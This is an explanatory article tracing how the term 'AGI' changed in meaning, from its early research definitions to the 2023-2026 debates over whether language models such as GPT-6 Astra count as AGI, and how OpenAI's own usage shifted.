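# How the meaning of AGI changed in public and policy discourse after 2022

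## What did AGI mean before ChatGPT?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a name for AI that can deal with many different kinds of problem, roughly as a person can. Most earlier AI programs handled one speciality, such as chess or medical diagnosis. A small group of researchers adopted the name in the early 2000s for what they saw as a distant goal, and for most of the next two decades it was used mainly by AI researchers and futurists. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, which is a model that has learned to predict text. Executives, journalists and officials then took up the term, but did not all mean the same thing by it.

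The term AGI was already imprecise before it reached the public. The people who coined and spread it disagreed about what would count as AGI, and several of them said so in print.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. The paper discussed how new technologies might upset the balance between armed states. It used "advanced artificial general intelligence" for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can replace humans in essentially any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle. Gubrud did not think such systems had to be conscious and did not expect progress to stop at the human level. Even a machine that only reproduced human intelligence would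 probably exceed human capability in practice, because it would never tire and factories could produce copies without educating each one for twenty years.

A second group coined the same phrase without knowing of the first. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin in about 2002 on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial and emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm but liked the alternatives less. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for much the same thing, but that phrase implied that all existing systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has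 one. The new name also echoed the "g factor", the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel acknowledged that the name was flawed, because no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is.

Goertzel and Pennachin (2006) published the book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, in November 2006. About forty researchers attended a workshop that same year. Pei Wang (2007), in the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence*, which Wang still updates, recounts that the group went on to start its own conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009, because mainstream AI did not share its outlook. (All this concerns the English term; the Chinese policy term that can translate as AGI has an origin of its own to explain.)

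### The complaint behind the word "general"

That outlook was partly a complaint about the rest of the field. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel objected that the vast majority of AI research had turned to "narrow AI", programs that do one specialised thing such as playing chess or proving theorems. They argued that AGI had been the field's original aim, that researchers had dropped it because it was hard, and that it had since come to be seen as impossible, like a perpetual motion machine.

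IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was the stock example of a system that was not AGI. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but could not apply that skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming. They made the same point about Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011. Using Watson's technology for insurance or call-centre work would have taken new programming and human scoring of the relevant data, which they likened to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

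*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, argued that even a large bundle of narrow programs would not count as general. It called such a bundle "Kludge AI" and described it as superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. The bundle could not necessarily take on an arbitrary new problem or apply what it had learned in one domain to another. MIRI admitted that the case is awkward, since individual humans are also terrible or mediocre at most things. On this view, humans differ from the bundle because they can learn new skills, which matters much more than how many skills they already have.

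### Three kinds of definition

Legg later wrote the most exact of the early definitions with Marcus Hutter. They called what they were defining machine intelligence, not AGI, but generality was central to it. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) says that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts and receives signals back, and an environment is anything it might face, such as a game, a puzzle or a job. One of the signals is a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing, and achieving goals means collecting reward.

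Their formula turns this into a single score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent and μ is one environment in E, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected reward in that environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so the factor in front of V halves the environment's weight for every extra bit. The score is the sum of the agent's expected rewards across all environments, with simpler environments counting more.

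Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it collects a lot of reward only in chess, a fairly complicated environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter compared it with a crude learning program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats the action that brought the most reward. Deep Blue would easily beat that program at chess, but the program gets a higher overall score because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

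No program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) conceded in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the measure's definition is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of performance across many environments but rejects the measure's preference for simple ones. For the history of the word AGI, it matters more that the scale has no mark for human-level intelligence and no score at which a system becomes AGI.

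Other researchers defined AGI by comparison with humans. Adams and colleagues aimed for a system that could learn, replicate and possibly exceed human performance across the full breadth of cognitive abilities, and they laid out a route to it that followed a child's development from birth to adulthood. Their goal is closer to what most people would now guess AGI means, but it doesn't specify whether the comparison is with a typical adult, an expert in each field, or the best who ever lived. It also needs tests, and the proposed ones varied widely. MIRI listed several in what it considered increasing order of difficulty, including a program fooling half the judges in a thirty-minute conversation, a robot working out how to make coffee in an unfamiliar American house, and a robot enrolling at a university and earning a degree.

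The test at the top of MIRI's list was the employment test, which Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed in 2005. The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the passage in which Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. His sample jobs were deliberately ordinary and included computer programmer, paralegal, proofreader, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected that some colleagues might find the test far too difficult, and asked what else they thought human-level AI meant, given that humans do all of those jobs.

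Nilsson then softened the test. As MIRI noted, machines only had to be able to automate the jobs, whether or not anyone had done so, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway. A thousand special-purpose machines could together pass the test, because it only counts jobs. Nilsson saw this and argued for building general-purpose systems that can learn and be taught any of the jobs, but the test does not require this.

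OpenAI also defined AGI in terms of work. Its Charter, published in April 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This resembles Nilsson's test but sets a higher bar, since Nilsson required only that jobs be done acceptably. The Charter also has no list of jobs like Nilsson's, which included manual labour, and does not say whether physical work counts. Nor does it specify a test or who would judge the result, which became a practical concern once OpenAI and Microsoft built a contract on the wording. Surveys of experts commonly use a definition that is considerably easier to meet than OpenAI's. They ask about *high-level machine intelligence*, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes as being able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

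### Generality and skill

Much of the later argument about AGI conflates generality (the breadth of tasks a system can attempt) with performance (how well it does them).

A pocket calculator performs superbly but has almost no generality. Pennachin and Goertzel remarked that people cannot imitate one without unreasonably long delays, but nobody concludes that the calculator is close to AGI. GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI released in 2019, was the reverse case. It would attempt a translation, a summary, a news story or an answer to a factual question without separate training for each. It did most of these badly, producing poor translations and summaries with garbled details. Even so, it had a kind of breadth that neither the calculator nor Deep Blue had.

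By 2010, Goertzel had offered a formal definition of the generality of intelligence, separate from its degree. Most definitions of AGI combine the two. Legg and Hutter add them into one number, so a system that does modestly well at many tasks can score higher than one that excels at a few. In the Charter's phrase, "most" sets the breadth and "outperform" sets the level. Someone who cares mainly about breadth can therefore consider a mediocre language model already general, while someone who cares about the level does not, even if they agree on everything the model can do.

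### How far apart the definitions were

Definitions of AGI from before ChatGPT disagree about a program that does every desk job better than most people who hold it, but has no body and learns nothing new after training. Under OpenAI's Charter, it may well be AGI, depending on how much economically valuable work happens at desks. It would score highly on Nilsson's test, which measures the fraction of human jobs a machine can do, but would fail at physical jobs such as dishwashing. Legg and Hutter's formula would score its intelligence without setting a threshold for AGI. Pennachin and Goertzel would have rejected it because they held that only a system capable of learning can achieve intelligence. They also wrote of AGI as software with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings", which puts them at odds with Gubrud, who had dismissed consciousness as irrelevant.

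The deepest of these splits was probably over the role of learning. Goertzel (2007) described an AGI system as able to reflect on itself and to learn and adapt creatively. Legg and Hutter likewise held that solving a hard problem immediately depends on experience, while intelligence is the ability to adapt quickly. By that standard, a bright child may be more intelligent than a well-informed adult. The job-based definitions count what a system can do, however it acquired the ability.

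Even the word "general" had no settled meaning. Wang distinguishes systems that can solve every problem humans can solve, systems that can solve every problem a computer could in principle solve, and systems that can at least try any problem that can be represented to them. Wang says critics use a fourth meaning, that AGI solves all problems, which no AGI research has proposed. Wang thinks many current disputes about language models go back to the first meaning, which measures systems against human problem-solving.

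Adams and colleagues admitted that their 2009 planning workshop had begun with no commonly agreed target. Three years later Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on the theory of AGI, wrote that the field still had no consensus on its objective and that a shared attitude more or less held it together. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) goes further, classing general intelligence among what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts: terms of praise, internally complex and open to revision, which rival parties use while knowing that others use them differently. That seems about right, although the early researchers did agree that AGI was different from narrow AI and that nobody had built it. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that none of the approaches in their book had been terribly successful yet, and MIRI in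 2013 thought AGI was probably several decades off.

### What would count as a change

Linguists call a gradual change in a word's meaning *semantic drift*. A word can become much more common without changing its meaning, so more frequent use is not evidence of drift. AGI had no single meaning before ChatGPT, so the evidence has to be either that one speaker or company used the term differently at two dates, or that one of the old meanings displaced the others.

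Before ChatGPT, nearly everyone who defined AGI was describing something that did not yet exist. People later began to apply the term to systems already on sale, but this did not always change its meaning. If a program passes Nilsson's test as Nilsson wrote it, calling it AGI is consistent with the earlier meaning. The meaning drifts when the speaker has also lowered the standard or replaced it with a different one. Wang now observes that many people, influenced by the media and large companies, take AGI and large language models to be the same thing. Wang is not a neutral observer, having spent decades on a rival approach, but equating the two would have puzzled the people at the 2006 workshop.

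Other speakers raised the bar for AGI until it meant superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. This shift had precedents. Gubrud wrote "rival or surpass" in 1997, and The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), reporting on the Charter, described OpenAI's aim as making machines smarter than people. That claim is looser than the Charter's own and in some ways larger. People had been raising the bar for machine intelligence even earlier. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, but hardly anyone thought so once machines had won at chess. MIRI expected to need a new working definition of AGI within twenty years, as AGI drew nearer.

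The last change is the use of AGI without a definition. Early researchers disagreed about what the term meant, but they usually wrote down their definitions, so readers could see how Nilsson's differed from Legg's. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the current confusion about whether AGI is near, or already here, to people using different definitions without saying so. This change is the hardest to measure, because a speaker who gives no definition leaves nothing to compare with an earlier one.

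## On what grounds were existing AI systems called AGI?

In 2023, people who called products like ChatGPT AGI based their case on breadth, since one model could attempt almost any task that someone could put into words. By 2026 the evidence was much stronger, because supporters of the claim could also point to expert-level results in science and mathematics. However, two of the best-known claims that year did not define AGI.

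### The argument from breadth

Microsoft researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" in March 2023, the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), this was the paper that made explicit the claim that large language models have a form of general intelligence. Its evidence was that GPT-4 could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Deep Blue and Watson would have needed reprogramming to move from one of these fields to another. The title refers only to "sparks" of general intelligence, which is a weaker claim than calling GPT-4 an AGI.

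*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) cites the Microsoft paper as an example of open-ended testing, where a person may have to judge the quality of an answer. Morris and colleagues expected such tests to be harder to standardise than ordinary benchmarks but closer to real use.

It is hard to know whether a problem is new to a model. If the model was trained on a vast amount of internet text, its training data may include something very similar to a problem its testers thought they had invented. The AI researcher François Chollet had argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. Impressive answers therefore can't establish how general GPT-4 was, though this doesn't show that it lacked generality.

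The October 2023 magazine essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Stanford computer scientist Peter Norvig, made the bolder claim that AGI already existed. It treats generality as the key property of AGI and defines narrow systems as those that perform a set of tasks their engineers chose and trained them for. By this definition, training a system on many tasks doesn't make it general, because it still can't perform tasks outside that set.

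Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue in their essay that language models are general. The models cover any topic that people have written about online, perform many kinds of task, work with images and sometimes sound as well as text, and converse in dozens of languages. They also learn from instructions, so a user can describe a task the designers never imagined, such as finding pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, and the model will attempt it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admit that the models of 2023 invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but they don't think such flaws make the models less general. They say that fixing every flaw, including those humans share, would take a superintelligence. They compare the models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was feeble by later standards but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

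The essay's strongest point is the one about instructions. It partly answers the older demand that an AGI must be able to learn, since a model can pick up a made-up word game from a description, which Deep Blue could not do. However, the model retains what it learns this way only while the text is in its context window. The ENIAC comparison is weaker. ENIAC was general because it could run loops and conditional instructions, but nobody has an equally exact criterion for a language model, and the essay describes general intelligence as a scorecard with many dimensions rather than a yes-or-no matter.

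The essay makes claims about the quality of models' performance as well as its breadth. It says that they perform "competently" at nearly any information task that humans can do in words and that can be scored. That is hard to reconcile with the models' arithmetic errors and with the essay's own remark that models which pass law and medical exams are not qualified to be lawyers or doctors.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also give four reasons why most commentators would not agree: healthy doubts about the tests, loyalty to rival theories of AI, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic consequences. Only the doubts about the tests bear directly on whether the models are general. The other three might explain why somebody resists the conclusion, but they don't show that the person is wrong. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig do answer critics whose theories require an AGI to be built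 in a certain way, arguing that passing a good test should be enough and that people should amend the test if it isn't good enough.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within about a week with *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), which placed the essay in a tradition of premature announcements going back to the 1960s. A podcast episode, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), called the claim "a maze of hype and moving goalposts".

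### ChatGPT as "emerging" AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind agreed that generality was crucial but thought it had to come with performance. They argued that if a model can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct, its generality is not yet good enough. One of them, Shane Legg, had suggested the name AGI about twenty years earlier.

"Levels of AGI" proposed a grid for classifying AI systems. Its two columns separate narrow systems from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Its rows grade performance against people. The general column from the current version of the paper appears below, without level zero, which is for systems that involve no AI.

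| Level | Performance on most tasks | General systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | None yet |
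| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | None yet |

"Levels of AGI" grades a system on its performance across most tasks, so a few brilliant results don't raise the grade. It rated leading language models, as of September 2023, "competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. It therefore classed ChatGPT as an "Emerging AGI". The paper rated the chess computer Deep Blue "exceptional", but as narrow AI.

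The grid shows that much of the disagreement was about definitions. Morris and colleagues matched Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view to the emerging level, many older definitions (including Legg's) to the competent level, and OpenAI's Charter to the exceptional level. In late 2023, ChatGPT was therefore already AGI by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, one level short by many older definitions, and three levels short by the Charter's. People could disagree about whether ChatGPT was AGI even if they agreed completely about what it could do.

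The percentiles in *Levels of AGI* are less exact than they look, because the paper doesn't list the tasks or say what share of them a system must pass. It also calls its own placements of systems approximate. The label "Emerging AGI" is ambiguous too, since it could mean either a low grade of AGI or something that isn't AGI yet. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* mistakenly reports that the framework denied current systems any level of genuine AGI, although the framework classes ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI". The mistake is easy to make because the framework also lists language models as competent narrow AI for some tasks, and it describes "Competent AGI", which no system had reached, as closest to what many people had meant by AGI.

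### The argument from human standards

In a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that language models already had human-level general intelligence. Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, quotes parts of the comment in its post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and Erika Johnson describes the argument for the University of California.

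The comment starts from a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. It requires ability across many domains, with real depth in each. It drops requirements that no individual person meets, or that people meet only by an accident of biology, so a general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, master every field, work like a human brain or surpass humans.

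Chen and colleagues set out tiers of evidence rather than one decisive test. The lowest tier requires adequate conversation. Johnson notes that in a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues held that leading models had met all but the top tier. They argued that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, based on what those people say and do, without looking inside their heads.

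Several critics attacked that last step. In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin revived an old thought experiment about a look-up table big enough to hold a good response to anything anyone might type. The table would pass every written test, but nobody would call it intelligent, so behaviour alone is not enough to show intelligence. Maudlin thought it reasonable to give a person more credit than a machine for the same answer, because we know that the person produced it in roughly the way we would. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traced the comment's reasoning to functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on what it does.

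In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argued that because we know how language models generate text, we can explain their behaviour without assuming any intelligence, and that a case for AGI would need behaviour that the mechanism could not fully explain. This standard is too demanding, because a program's mechanism always accounts for its output. No program could meet it, yet Vannacci says AGI is possible in principle. Knowing the mechanism also explains less than it seems to. Bergen told Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

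Maudlin's objection is a good argument against the view that AGI must have a mind. It does not apply to Nilsson's employment test, OpenAI's Charter or the DeepMind grid, which define AGI only by what a system can do. For example, a look-up table that did every job acceptably would pass Nilsson's test.

Two other commenters criticised the argument's reasoning. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the tasks humans can do, then dismiss the demand for bodily skills as biased towards humans. They could have avoided this inconsistency by limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues did. Will Conner objected to how Chen and colleagues treat autonomy. They concede that language models don't form independent goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Conner thought this assumed what it needed to prove,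 since some experts hold that forming and pursuing new goals is part of general intelligence. It is also part of the Charter's definition, which begins with "highly autonomous systems".

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus focus on the gap between how models perform on tests and how they perform in the world. They argue that companies train models on benchmarks or similar material, so high scores may not hold up when conditions change slightly. Their most telling evidence is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a confident verdict. If models give equally confident answers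 when they are guessing, a high average score is a poor guide to when people can rely on them.

Their economic evidence is less convincing. They cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but that figure depends on how fast firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do. Their remarks on mathematics are now out of date. They played down AI solutions to open problems as rapid recombination of known techniques. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported that the model of that name helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, down from the previous best of 240. It also reported that the model had improved a term in another bound on prime gaps that had stood for over 80 years.

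Each side has plenty of evidence, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) suggests this is because AI systems combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, sometimes within a single area. The paper treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, not as one unified capacity. If that is right, "human-level" isn't a single point on a scale that a model has either reached or not.

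### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). His other remarks were more tentative. He said "For me personally, I do think we're there", but left users to decide whether Astra was AGI, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* relays a report that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

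The ground Brockman stressed most was computer use, the ability to operate ordinary software through the screen as a person does. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Brockman saw this as a possible start of the AGI era and said AGI had arrived in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment once expected. Computer use could look like generality because a model that works from the screen can at least attempt anything an office worker does at a desk. Previously, developers had mostly written a separate connector for each program they wanted an AI to use, and many programs did not allow one. Astra was not the first model with this ability, as Forlini notes that Anthropic had offered a test version of it in 2024.

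Brockman came closest to a definition in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. The interviewer suggested that real AGI might have to keep learning after its training ends. Brockman replied that it is a detail whether a model's memory is in its weights or in notes it writes for itself. He said the real question was whether the model behaves as you would expect of "a real AI", one that can learn from you and adapt to your needs. This standard is closer to the learning-based definitions of the early AGI researchers than to OpenAI's own Charter, but it is circular. Brockman also predicted that somewhere among the previous model, Astra and the next one, OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

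In its written announcement, OpenAI called Astra "a new generation of intelligence" but did not claim that it was AGI. It used "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks.

Within days, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) notes that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, is a major partner of OpenAI, so Huang had a business interest in the claim. The same article reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

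A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which is linked to the field's conference and journal, published a response titled *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The response notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, test or threshold, so it compares Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. These include Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, the coffee test, the DeepMind levels, long-standing benchmarks for robotics and driving, and a list of ten hard tasks from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

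Much of that comparison remained open because nobody had tried Astra on many of the tests. For the imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also warned against pooling the achievements of different systems. In the same few days, OpenAI disclosed a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. An unreleased model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. The work is impressive evidence about OpenAI's research, but only the formalisation and verification are evidence about Astra.

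Breadth is no obvious reason to single out Astra either. In OpenAI's own results table, Astra scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which ranks models on overall ability, while its main rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scores 65.7. If Astra was AGI because it could do many things well, Claude Fable 5.1 probably was too.

### One model, two scores

The number most often cited with the claim was 99.9%, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. Ordinary people can solve every game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which made the benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Earlier in 2026, its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18%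 for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a second score for Astra, 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the same model produced both scores with different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls its tools and what it remembers between requests. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long session so the model can keep using its earlier work.

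Memory therefore explains the gap. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. OpenAI had already made this argument about an earlier model in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

Astra's scores of 99.9% with its memory intact and 62.7% on the standard harness are both legitimate. People playing the games can remember what they were thinking a move ago, so a model without that memory has a handicap that no human player faced, and customers will normally use Astra with its memory intact. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and supplies all the information needed to win, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with it. But OpenAI's table misleadingly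 compares Astra's 99.9% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored without such help, when the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. Strands Agents reports that Opus 5 reached 99.95% with a harness that Strands makes. That is a vendor's figure, but it suggests that a near-perfect score was not unique to Astra.

Even the lower score was a major advance. With its memory preserved, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way, but it still said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many situations in life.

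### Who moved the goalposts?

People who say AGI is here often accuse sceptics of raising the standard whenever a machine meets it. A fair amount of evidence supports them. People stopped treating chess as a test of intellect once computers won at it. Morris and colleagues took language models' success at some versions of the Turing test as a sign that the test was inadequate. ARC-AGI is in its third version, and its makers were already discussing what the next benchmarks should measure when they published Astra's results.

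Some sceptics also set a standard that is very hard to meet. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there would surely be "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He may well be right, but if one such failure is enough to disqualify a system, it could outdo professionals at almost everything and still not count as AGI. Chen and colleagues have a point that critics ask more of machines than of any individual person.

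Replacing a test can be fair, however, if a system can pass it without having the ability it was meant to measure. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept this, saying that people should amend inadequate tests. It matters whether the critic said beforehand what a pass would prove. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Marcus and Brundage named their ten tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality, which gives Marcus a standard that others can check.

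The opposite charge is that companies and their allies have lowered the standard for AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that the term kept a broadly stable meaning for years, until some people weakened it, often as commercial incentives grew. They count economic definitions among the later redefinitions, but Nilsson proposed the employment test in 2005, before Legg and Hutter published the formula that Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat as the original standard. The charge also fits poorly with the academic argument that AGI has arrived, which came to rest on harder achievements between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accepted models that made mistakes in arithmetic, whereas in 2026 Chen and colleagues relied on olympiad medals and PhD-level problem-solving.

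It fits OpenAI better, because OpenAI had a written standard in its Charter. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticises the Charter for making economic value the measure of intelligence, but its definition does at least require a comparison with human workers. Most of the results OpenAI published for Astra compare it with other models. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, two tests of practical work, but these scores don't show how a person in the job would have done. Brockman did not claim that Astra met the Charter's definition or say that OpenAI had abandoned it. An appeal to "most people's AGI threshold" lets each listener choose the standard, so nobody can show that it has been met or missed.

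## How did AI companies change their use of the term?

OpenAI published three definitions of AGI between 2018 and 2025, and the last one set a clearly lower standard than the first. Its leaders then began to discuss whether AGI had arrived, without defining the term. Other companies mostly replaced the term. Anthropic preferred "powerful AI", and Meta and Microsoft turned to "superintelligence". Google DeepMind kept "AGI" but defined several levels of it.

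These are the main statements from OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT:

| Date | Speaker and purpose | Meaning given to AGI | Had it arrived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | OpenAI, explaining how it would prepare for AGI | Systems "generally smarter than humans" | No |
| July 2024 | OpenAI executives, briefing staff on progress | None; a scale of five levels | Company at level 1 |
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, looking back on OpenAI's history | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" | No, but OpenAI knew how to build it |
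| February 2025 | Altman, on the economics of AI | Human level, in many fields | No, but it was coming into view |
| December 2025 | Altman, in a podcast interview | None | Yes, "we built AGIs" |
| July 2026 | Altman, in a podcast interview | None reported | No, but "very close" |
| September 2026 | Greg Brockman, launching GPT-6 Astra | A "mission concept or spiritual concept" | Yes, in his personal view |

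### OpenAI's written definitions

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This dropped the Charter's requirement of high autonomy and its comparison with humans at economically valuable work. The new definition is also harder to apply. Rebecca Johnson, the evaluation researcher who criticised the Charter, asked in Information Age which humans OpenAI meant, what the systems had to be smarter at, and what tools they could use.

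In 2023, OpenAI wrote about AGI as a future technology, discussing what would follow "if AGI is successfully created". It planned to release less powerful versions first, so that people and institutions could adjust. It expected the first AGI to be one point on a continuum, with progress probably continuing afterwards. It also warned about a "misaligned superintelligent AGI", meaning one with the wrong goals. OpenAI therefore treated superintelligence as a more advanced form of AGI, but two years later Altman was presenting it as a separate and more ambitious aim.

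OpenAI also made commitments that depend on the term. It promised to become more cautious as its systems got closer to AGI, and cited a Charter clause about helping other organisations instead of racing them in late-stage AGI development. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI is keeping such promises without knowing how close it thinks AGI is.

OpenAI's five-level scale was an attempt to be more specific. Bloomberg reported it in July 2024, after OpenAI executives presented it to staff. The levels were, in ascending order, chatbots, "reasoners", agents that act for a user, innovators that help with inventions, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. According to Fortune (2024), a reasoner would solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate working without tools. The executives put OpenAI at level 1 and close to level 2. OpenAI's levels were different kinds of activity,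 whereas DeepMind's grid from the previous year compared systems with percentiles of skilled adults.

No level was labelled AGI. Inquirer's *AGI* (2024) described the scale as a five-step plan for developing AGI, which suggests that AGI is the last step, but Altman told Bloomberg in January 2025 that some people would call each of the five levels AGI, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. By his account, people's standards were far apart, since the first level describes a chatbot and the last describes a machine that could replace a company's whole staff. He said AGI had become "a very sloppy term" and hoped the levels would give people a better idea of progress than arguing over whether something was AGI.

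In the same month, Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He didn't say which understanding he meant, and the Charter and the 2023 statement describe AGI differently. In the next paragraph, he wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

Some people took *Reflections* and hints from OpenAI employees to mean that the company already had AGI. About two weeks later, Altman denied it and told fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold, as Fortune (2025) reported. His denial was consistent with *Reflections*, where he had claimed only to know how to build AGI.

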